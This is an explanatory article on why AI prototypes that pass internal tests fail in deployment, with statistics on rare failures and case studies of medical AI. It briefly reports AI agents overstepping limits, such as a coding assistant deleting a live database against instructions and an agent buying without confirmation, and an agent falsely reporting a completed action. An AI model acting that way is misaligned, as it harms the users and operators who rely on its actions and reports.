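# Why teams underestimate how AI prototypes will fail with real users, sensitive data and attackers

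## What does a working AI prototype prove?

An AI prototype is a version of an AI system that a team builds to show that a task can be done. Its users are mostly its makers and the testers they invite. Deployment comes later, when the system goes into real use and the team does not fully choose the users, data or consequences. A system that did well as a prototype can still fail badly once deployed. In May 2026, for example, Meta discovered that outsiders were taking over Instagram accounts through its AI-assisted support tool, according to the company's *Incident Notification* (2026).

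A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three recent examples. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf, bought something without the required confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. All three systems had looked capable in internal assessments. Their failure modes have little in common, so a team that had tested for one would have learned almost nothing about the other two.

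### The parts, and an invented example

Most AI prototypes built recently contain a language model, a program that has been trained on large amounts of text and replies to the text it is given, called the prompt. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, the user's message and any documents the developer adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term general-purpose AI for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and language models are the best-known example. Because they can do so many tasks, a developer can build a prototype with little effort by describing the task in English and skipping most of the programming. A system that also takes actions through software tools, such as sending email or changing a database, is called an agent.

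Suppose an online shop that sells household goods wants to automate its refunds. (The shop and its numbers are invented.) Its developers write a page of instructions, add the refund policy, and connect a language model to three tools, one each for looking up orders, paying refunds and sending emails. Colleagues then write a test set, the collection of inputs on which a team measures a system before release. It contains 200 conversations, which they run once each against made-up orders. The developers count a conversation as a failure if the assistant makes the wrong decision, pays the wrong amount or shows one customer's details to another. The assistant passes all 200 conversations.

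After release it will hold 50,000 conversations a month. At that pace, customers will get through 200 conversations about every three hours.

### How the assistant differs from ordinary software

Older software for the same job would use a form. The customer picks an order from a list, ticks a reason and presses a button, and the program follows one of a limited number of branches. A programmer can write down what every branch should do, and a tester can try each of them. The refund assistant has a text box, where a customer can type a complaint in Portuguese, a joke or the whole of an email from the courier. The language model will produce some reply to all of these, with no error message to show that the input is outside what the developers had in mind. This is a large difference, but one of degree, since real programs quickly become too complex to specify and test completely, and ordinary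 software has plenty of bugs.

Even rewording the instructions can make an agent perform worse. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, then tested their agents on them. The drop in performance varied considerably between models, and many were sensitive to the rewording, although the newest did somewhat better. Most of the same models performed well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, which seems like a harder test.

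The shop also cannot say in advance what the right reply is to everything customers may type. Its policy allows returns within 30 days, but that doesn't settle what should happen if the parcel sat with a neighbour for a fortnight, or if the customer would like to keep a dented kettle for half the price. Two experienced clerks might well disagree, and then a tester has nothing to mark the assistant's answer against. The 2023 AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists several related ways in which AI risks differ from those of traditional software: the "ground truth", or known right answer, may not exist, the failure modes of large models are harder to predict, and teams find it difficult to determine what to test.

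The same request can also get different answers on different days. A language model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one, partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small, older models and found that at a temperature of 0.7 almost every repeat of a prompt produced a new text. Developers who want steadier behaviour set the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token. In theory the same prompt then always gets the same reply, but in the study one model still gave distinct outputs in about a quarter of runs at zero, and the other in about a tenth.

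*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. In one test at that setting, a model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 went on to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences arise because computers round as they add, so a sum can change very slightly when the order of addition changes. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects that order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the reply. What a customer reads therefore depends slightly on how many other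 people are using the server at that moment. Engineers can fix this by rewriting the arithmetic routines, which made all 1,000 replies identical, but in a separate speed test the improved version of those routines took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

Both birthplaces are correct, so the swap isn't a failure, but differences can grow. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found high unreliability at temperature zero and attributed it to small variations that compound from token to token and from turn to turn. A refund request usually takes several turns, so variations can compound there too.

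The shop cares about whether the outcome changes, and Rabanser and colleagues have the most useful evidence on this. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ran every task five times. One of their two sets of tasks simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds, changes bookings and processes cancellations. They scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task that succeeds or fails all five times scores 1, because the score measures only consistency, not skill. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The average score across tasks was low for every model, because agents that could solve a task often failed at it on another attempt.

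The customer-service evidence comes from only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, and a different agent design might have done better. It is still directly relevant to the shop's clean record, because each of the 200 conversations ran only once. A pass shows that the assistant can handle that conversation, but not whether it would do so again.

### What a demonstration leaves out

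A demo shows that the system can do the task on some inputs, which is useful to know because many ideas fail even at that. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the remaining gap in programming shorthand, as recorded in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025): "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In several programming languages, "any" is true if at least one item in a list passes a check, and "all" is true only if every item does.

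Requiring the assistant to get literally "all" refunds right is too strict, because human clerks get some wrong too. The shop needs to know how often the assistant will fail, on which inputs, and with what consequences, and it can learn very little about any of these from a demonstration.

A short demonstration reveals little about how often a system will fail. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled a ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo self-driving car, in about 2014. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later, he still regarded the job as unfinished. He counts progress in nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, and each nine takes as much work as the one before. By his rough count, five years at Tesla covered two or three nines. For the refund assistant,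 90% would mean 5,000 failed conversations a month, 99% would mean 500, 99.9% would mean 50 and 99.99% would mean 5. A ten-minute demonstration would probably look flawless at any of the last three levels.

Patel doubted that the comparison applies to language models. He pointed out that much of that decade went into teaching cars to perceive the road and handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, while language models already have a good deal of such general understanding. Releasing one in a new business might then be like moving a working self-driving car to another city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy replied that he was not sure how much the models can do without further work, since they are still fallible and have many gaps. He also qualified his own claim, saying that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures have serious consequences.

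The claim that each nine takes equal effort is one engineer's rule of thumb and isn't a sound basis for a budget. But measurements tend to support Karpathy's broader point. Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. Progress was moderate on customer-service tasks and almost absent on a set of general-assistant tasks. However, the newer models gave noticeably more accurate confidence estimates and broke noticeably fewer rules.

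Which inputs an AI fails on matters as much as how often it fails. *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, makes the general point that an AI's success is specific to its task and depends on the data it receives and the environment it works in. If the refund assistant failed on one conversation in a hundred, and every failure involved an order paid for with a gift card, the shop could avoid the failures by sending those orders to a clerk. If the same number of failures occurred at random, the shop wouldn't know which orders to send. The average success rate would be the same in both cases. It would help if the assistant could tell when it was likely to be wrong, so Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. On customer service tasks, the ratings have become better at separating successes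 from failures. On the general tasks they have not, and for some of the most recent models they got worse.

A prototype's mistakes do little harm because the money is imaginary and a colleague watching the screen notices the error and fixes the instructions. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between systems that assist a person, who reviews the output before it takes effect, and systems whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful in the first role and unacceptable in the second. The shop is moving its assistant from the first role to the second, and may not have noticed. In the simulated airline, severe violations were rare and the newest models had the fewest violations of any kind, but the rule that agents broke most often was the one about charging or refunding the correct amount, which is a concern for a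 shop that pays refunds without review.

### What release changes

More demonstrations like this would help less than one might hope, because release changes the conditions as well as the number of conversations. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, argues that controlled prompts at the prototype stage often mask instability, so an evaluation can look convincing but predict little. According to the paper, later conditions include a different mix of requests, vague or noisy instructions, slow tools, and model updates that disrupt previously stable behaviour. The paper classifies other people's findings and gives no rates for how often good prototypes fail after release. Much more careful testers than the invented shop have the same difficulty. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the *International AI Safety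 Report 2026* concludes that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance.

Most of the surprises the shop could face come from three changes. The system gets users nobody selected, handles records that can harm someone if they leak or change, and is exposed to people who want it to fail.

At the prototype stage, colleagues stand in for users. They know what the assistant is for, and some of them helped write the refund policy. They give the order number without being asked, write in whole sentences, raise one problem at a time and stop when they have an answer. The public includes people who type two words on a phone, are furious about something else, or have contacted the wrong shop.

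The prototype uses sample data in place of real customer records. If the refund assistant looks up the wrong order during testing, it shows a made-up customer's address. After release, the same mistake gives a stranger someone's home address, and a wrong call to the refund tool moves real money. MITRE observes that AI systems often have access to sensitive information about their users. The refund assistant needs such access because it has to see who bought what and where the parcel went.

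MITRE notes that simply deploying an AI creates something new to attack, but nobody who tested the prototype had a reason to attack it. The colleagues who played through the 200 conversations wanted the project to succeed, and none of them could have kept the money from a mistaken refund. A member of the public who persuades the assistant to refund a parcel that did arrive keeps the money, and can try forty different stories until one works.

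## How much can a clean test run say about rare failures?

The refund assistant's 200 passes are strong evidence against a high failure rate but only weak evidence against a low one. An assistant that failed in one conversation out of ten would almost never get through 200 without a mistake, but one that failed in one out of a thousand usually would. The rule of three gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run.

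### The rule of three

Let p be the share of conversations that the assistant gets wrong. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

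(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. For the shop's 200 tests, the bound is 1.5%, which allows up to 750 failures in a month of 50,000 conversations.

The 95% is easy to misread. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1.5%. It means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1.5% or more would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time. The shop's assistant may be much better than that, but the clean run can't show it, because assistants of very different quality would often get the same perfect score:

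| True failure rate | Chance of passing all 200 tests | Expected failures in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | less than one in a billion | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 500 |
| 1 in 200 | 37% | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 5 |

An assistant that fails once in 1,000 conversations therefore has about a four in five chance of a perfect score, and would then make about 50 mistakes a month in live use. To rule out failure rates above 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean tests, more than half a month of live conversations. At two minutes each, marking them would take a person 1,000 hours. All 30,000 would have to pass, because a single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the shop would then need about 47,000 tests in total to reach the same conclusion.

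The tests also have to be new to the system. If the developers ran the 200 conversations, saw twelve failures, and rewrote the instructions until everything passed, the final score mostly shows that they fixed those twelve. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from *TAU-bench Airline*, its public table of agents' scores on simulated airline tasks, because the file of demonstrations that the agent worked from contained examples from the test set.

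### Errors over many steps

To process a refund, the assistant has to identify the customer, find the order, apply the policy, work out the amount, call the refund tool and send an email. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A developer who tests the steps separately could measure 99% success on each one and still have a system that fails nearly one time in five. For the whole task to succeed 99.9% of the time, each step would have to succeed 99.995% of the time. By the rule of three, establishing that would take 60,000 tests of each step without a failure.

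This arithmetic is a useful warning, but it often describes real agents poorly because errors tend to occur together. If the assistant misreads the complaint at the start, it will probably look up the wrong order, apply the wrong rule and pay the wrong amount. Those three later errors fall in a conversation that had already failed, so more of the other conversations are free of errors. If each of 20 steps goes wrong 1% of the time, the share of flawless conversations can range from 80%, if no two errors fall in the same conversation, to 99%, if all 20 steps go wrong in the same conversations.

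An agent can also recover from an error. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of three older models working with files and databases. One task was to create files in a folder that did not exist yet, but the instructions did not mention that the folder was missing. An agent that tried to write a file right away got an error message, and could then create the folder and continue. Roig found that agents recovered inconsistently and sometimes kept repeating themselves. More recent models do better, and most of those Rabanser and colleagues tested coped well when tools failed.

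But these errors produce a message. If the assistant refunds $45 when it owes $54, the payment goes through normally, and no message prompts the assistant to correct the mistake.

A task can fail even when every step is correct. In one simulated banking task from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a customer asks to dispute a transaction and to raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer gave them, without allowing for the rule. Testing disputes and credit limits separately would not have revealed this failure, however many times each test ran.

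### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two common measures of repeated attempts are pass@k, which counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k, which counts it only if the agent succeeds in all k. Pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing a computer program that has to pass a set of checks. Pass^k suits work such as handling refund requests, where each customer gets one attempt and the shop needs eight successes if eight customers have the same problem. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently on each try, is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

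Real gaps can be larger. In Toloka's *TAU manufacturing*, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60% of simulated manufacturing tasks at least once in five runs and 6% in all five. Toloka sells the tasks, so it has an interest in showing they are hard, but both numbers come from the same model on the same tasks. When a presenter can retry failed tasks, the success rate in a demonstration is closer to the 60%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, along with customer-service tasks for measuring it. A language model plays the customer, the agent answers and uses the company's tools, and a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state. GPT-4o, among the best models of the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks. The retail tasks are the closest to the refund assistant's work. When GPT-4o tried each of them eight times, it succeeded all eight times on fewer than a quarter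 of them.

Those scores are out of date. *τ-knowledge*, from Sierra, the customer-service AI company that created the tests, reports that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt. Consistency has also improved, at least for some models. Rabanser and colleagues call it low across all the models they tested, but Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives that model 0.829 on their scale, where 1 means that every task ends the same way on every run. A score that high is possible only if most of the 26 tasks either always passed or always failed. GPT-5.5 still failed about a fifth of its attempts.

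The newer banking tasks are much harder. Shi and colleagues gave agents 97 tasks and 698 documents about the bank's products and rules, which the agents had to search while talking to the customer. In the set-up with the best repeated-run result, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 24.74% of its attempts and solved 13.40% of the tasks four times out of four. Giving agents the documents they needed, so they didn't have to search, raised the best scores only to 39.69% and 26.80%. Sierra later tested GPT-5.5 and got 37.4% for single attempts and 20.6% for all four. By the start of December 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of these tasks, was 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max. That score is an average over attempts, so it doesn't show how many tasks the model would pass every time.

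GPT-5.2's two scores show that its failures cluster by task. If every task had the same 24.74% chance of success, the agent would pass about 0.4% of tasks four times in a row, but it passed more than 30 times as many. There must therefore be some tasks that it nearly always solves and many that it nearly always fails.

This is partly good news for the shop, which can have a clerk handle the requests that nearly always fail, as it could with the gift-card orders. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The researchers ran models at temperature zero where they could, and note that this may make the models look more reliable than they would be at settings chosen for accuracy.

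But running the shop's 200 conversations 150 times each would not produce 30,000 independent draws from everything customers might ask, because the runs would be clustered around the same 200 conversations. If all 30,000 runs passed, the shop would know a great deal about those conversations but little about the others that customers will start. The same problem can arise within the original 200. If five colleagues each wrote 40 variations on one complaint, the effective number of tests is closer to five than to 200.

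### Forecasting from near misses

Rerunning the same conversations can still help with rare failures if the team records how often each conversation fails. One that goes wrong once in 50 runs is a near miss that a single test will probably not catch. A few near misses may indicate how bad the worst live conversation will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method.

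The researchers estimate, for each test query, the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, and keep only the ten highest values. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the number of queries it takes to find one that bad. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the points at the extreme end should lie close to a straight line, so the researchers fit a line to the ten points and extend it. They can then use the step from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 to forecast the worst in 100,000.

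To test this, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions for making it. They forecast the risk from a small sample of the queries and compared the forecasts with results from a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single worst query, 72% of forecasts across a range of sample sizes came that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction for a team deciding whether to release. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, was too low 72% of the time.

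An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten is rough. For the shop, it would be the difference between 5 failures a month and 50, or between 50 and 500. But without it, a test set with no failures would give only an upper limit on the failure rate, from the rule of three.

The result may not carry over to refunds. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can read directly from the model in one calculation. A wrong refund can take many forms, so the shop would have to run each conversation repeatedly and count the failures. The researchers also tried this on a smaller scale, with 100 and sometimes 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. For 200 conversations, 100 replies each would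 mean 20,000 runs, which a program would have to mark. If none of them failed, the shop would have no failure rates to fit a line to.

The same paper has an experiment closer to ordinary business use. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether it would resist being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it has real tools.

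Jones and colleagues also show that risk can build up without any single bad query. If each of 50,000 conversations in a month had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing a customer's address, the chance of at least one leak that month would be 39%, but no amount of ordinary testing would single out a conversation to worry about.

### Failures that the tests do not count

A clean run means only that the system passed the checks its team chose. Microsoft illustrates this in its introduction to ThinkingBox, its tool for testing agents, with a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. A grader who read only the conversation would probably pass the agent, and the guest would discover the mistake at check-in. ThinkingBox therefore inspects the records the agent leaves behind.

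Checking the records fixes that problem but leaves others. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but never verifies the caller's identity, because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The database ends up correct, but the agent would also have accepted a caller who had guessed the reference. To catch this, someone has to examine the agent's steps as well as the result.

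The answer key can also be wrong. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, some keys for the original airline tasks contained wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to break the airline's policy by canceling flights that weren't eligible for cancellation.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines a measurement as blind to a type of failure if its value looks the same whether or not the system is failing in that way, and no other signal reveals the difference. The paper distinguishes between failures the team could have detected using signals it already had and failures that no use of those signals would have revealed. If the refund assistant says it has sent an email but hasn't, the shop can find out by checking the mail log. If a customer falsely reports a missing parcel and the shop gets no delivery data, nothing in its records will show that the refund was a mistake.

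Bajaj cites a 2026 study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the drop.

The frequency of such failures is much less certain. Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and classed 19 of them, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people learned of the failure from an audit, a review or a complaint. Five of the 19 are evaluation failures, a category that Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj also assigned the labels. A second engineer sorted 20 incidents into the paper's categories of failure and agreed on every one, but did not check whether the incidents were silent. Court records and press reports are also an unrepresentative sample, since a failure that an alarm catches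 within minutes seldom reaches a court. The 53% is best read as a sign that silent failures are not unusual.

Checks that miss some failures weaken the bound given by the rule of three. If the shop's checks catch only a fraction d of failures, 200 clean tests put a bound of 3/200 on the failures the checks catch and 3/(200 × d) on all failures. If the checks catch half, the bound rises from 1.5% to 3%, or 1,500 failures a month. Clean tests put no bound on a type of failure that the checks never catch. For example, the developers count only wrong decisions, wrong amounts and leaked details. If the assistant promises customers that their money will arrive the same day and it takes a week, even 30,000 test conversations could record no failures.

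### The same mix of requests

The rule of three and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues both assume that the test conversations come from the same mix as the live ones. If 3% of live conversations involve a gift card but none of the shop's 200 test conversations do, the assistant could fail all 1,500 gift-card conversations a month and still have a perfect test score. That would be twice the supposed maximum of 750 failures. A random sample of 200 live conversations would almost certainly have included a few about gift cards, but colleagues at the shop made up the test conversations.

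Engineers who certify aircraft or industrial equipment make this assumption explicit. Rabanser and colleagues explain that reliability is classically defined as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition depends on an operational profile, which describes the demands the system will face. They argue that nobody can yet write such a profile for a language-model agent, which may encounter any web page, tool or instruction. A refund assistant has a narrower job, but users can still type anything into it. Even carefully built tests simplify those users. Shi and colleagues say their simulated customers lack much of the variety of real ones, including differences in expertise, local expressions and imperfect grammar.

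Researchers call it distribution shift when the live mix of requests differs from the tested one. An attacker can make the difference as large as possible by choosing the inputs most likely to fail. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or from a small trial with real users. The shop's years of customer emails to its clerks would be a better start than requests its staff invented. However, a trial this month cannot include next month's requests, and people may not write to an assistant the way they wrote to a clerk.

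## Why does accuracy fall when real inputs arrive?

An AI system can fail more often in live use than in testing because the public sends a different mix of requests than the testers did. If the public sends more of the kinds of request that the system handles badly, its overall failure rate rises even though its failure rate for each kind stays the same.

### The arithmetic of distribution shift

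Sort the requests into types. Let wᵢ be the share of all requests that belong to type i, and fᵢ the share of those that the system gets wrong. The overall failure rate R is then

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Suppose the refund assistant receives only two types of request. Clear requests, which include the order number and describe the problem, fail 0.1% of the time. Ambiguous ones, such as a complaint that could be about any of three recent parcels, fail 10% of the time. The colleagues who wrote the tests wrote clearly, so only 5% of the test conversations are ambiguous, and the failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. If 40% of the public's requests are ambiguous, the failure rate rises to 4.1%. In a month of 50,000 conversations, that means about 2,000 failures instead of the 300 expected from the tests.

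An assistant that fails 0.6% of the time passes 200 tests in a row about 30% of the time, so the shop's clean run would not be surprising. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, but only for the test mix, and the live failure rate would be nearly three times that bound.

A test set with the wrong mix also contains too few of the requests that matter. Only ten of the shop's 200 tests (5%) are ambiguous requests, and an assistant that fails one in ten such requests would pass all ten tests about 35% of the time. If the shop had written 100 ambiguous conversations, it would almost certainly have seen failures. It could then have estimated the failure rate for each type of request and weighted it by that type's share of live requests, using the old customer emails to help guess the shares.

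In the ambiguous-requests example, the distribution of inputs changes, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Distribution shift also includes changes unrelated to how customers write.

In label shift, the outcomes become more or less common, but each outcome still produces the same kinds of input. For example, the shop might add a check for customers who falsely report missing parcels, which catches 90% of false reports and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one report in ten is false, two-thirds of the flagged customers are lying. If only one in a hundred is false, the check's error rates stay the same, but only about 15% of the flagged customers are lying, so the clerks mostly question honest people.

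Concept shift means the right answer to the same input changes. If the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14, a request on day 20 that deserved a refund last week should now be refused. Collecting newer emails wouldn't reveal the problem because they look the same as the old ones, so someone has to correct the answer key.

### Why the test score cannot choose between models

The formula needs a failure rate for every type of request, including types missing from the test set. A good score on other types is a poor guide to these rates, partly because of how machine-learning systems learn. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the answers in the examples, even if the pattern holds only in those examples. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes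 a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous, so the ink predicted cancer in the collected photographs, but it would be absent when a new patient came for a diagnosis.

Test photographs from the same collection contain the same ink, so the shortcut raises the test score. D'Amour and colleagues argue that models can also differ in ways that don't change the score. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test data that resembles the training data. The procedure then returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

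Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. A larger model trained on far more data scored 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies still varied several times more on them than on the ordinary images.

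The researchers found similar differences in a medical system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in their random starting point, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that the training data did not include. The versions' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain the extra variation. In a similar test of a skin-disease system, some versions had larger accuracy gaps between skin types than others, but the samples were small and the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

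These experiments used models trained for a single task. The refund shop has not trained a model, but it does choose between models and between versions of its instructions. Suppose one version looks up the delivery date in the order record, while another uses whatever date the customer gives. If the customer gives the correct date in all 200 test conversations, both versions score 200. To tell them apart, the shop needs a stress test, which is a set of inputs designed to reveal a particular difference, such as a few conversations where the customer gives a wrong date. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the version that does better on the stress test need not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

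### Retinal screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Google developed a deep-learning system to detect it in photographs. Before nurses used the system in Thai clinics, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All of the images were "gradable", or clear enough to judge. Clinics also produce photographs that are not, so the study left out a type of input that the system would receive in practice.

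Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then studied the system in use by observing work and interviewing nurses in eleven clinics. The clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The researchers found that several social and environmental factors affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Observation and interviews are a good way to find such causes, but they do not produce an error rate to compare with the earlier test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the study as a warning, writing in his letter *From Proof of Concept to Production* that the technology "isn't working well in production yet".

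*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study, gives a more favourable picture of the system's accuracy. Researchers screened 7,940 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020 and analysed results from 7,651. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. But patients with ungradable photographs got a referral, and a retina specialist checked every image. The 94.7% is therefore good evidence for the system in clinics with those arrangements, but weaker evidence elsewhere.

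### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill quickly, so hospitals want to recognise it early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-records software, built a model that uses hospital records to score each patient's risk every few minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

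*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the chance that the model gives a random stay with sepsis a higher score than a random stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. At the hospital's alert setting, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%, yet raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

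Part of the difference comes from how each side defined and dated sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and left out alerts that came after the clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition and timing of sepsis. Still, alerts that come after doctors have acted are of limited use to a hospital that wants early warnings.

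In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this timing matters, using 77,582 hospital stays, also from Michigan and partly from the same period. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after the first sign that a clinician had begun to treat or test for sepsis. Clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases.

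The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. This is the same kind of shortcut as the surgical ink. It may not explain the whole drop, because a model also has less information early in a stay.

The mix of patients also affected accuracy. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. A hospital that relied on another hospital's results could therefore have badly overestimated or underestimated the model's accuracy for its own patients.

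In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on the same patients, across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90, an improvement on the weakness that Kamran and colleagues had found. All four health systems had tuned the model locally, so the study doesn't show how well it works without tuning.

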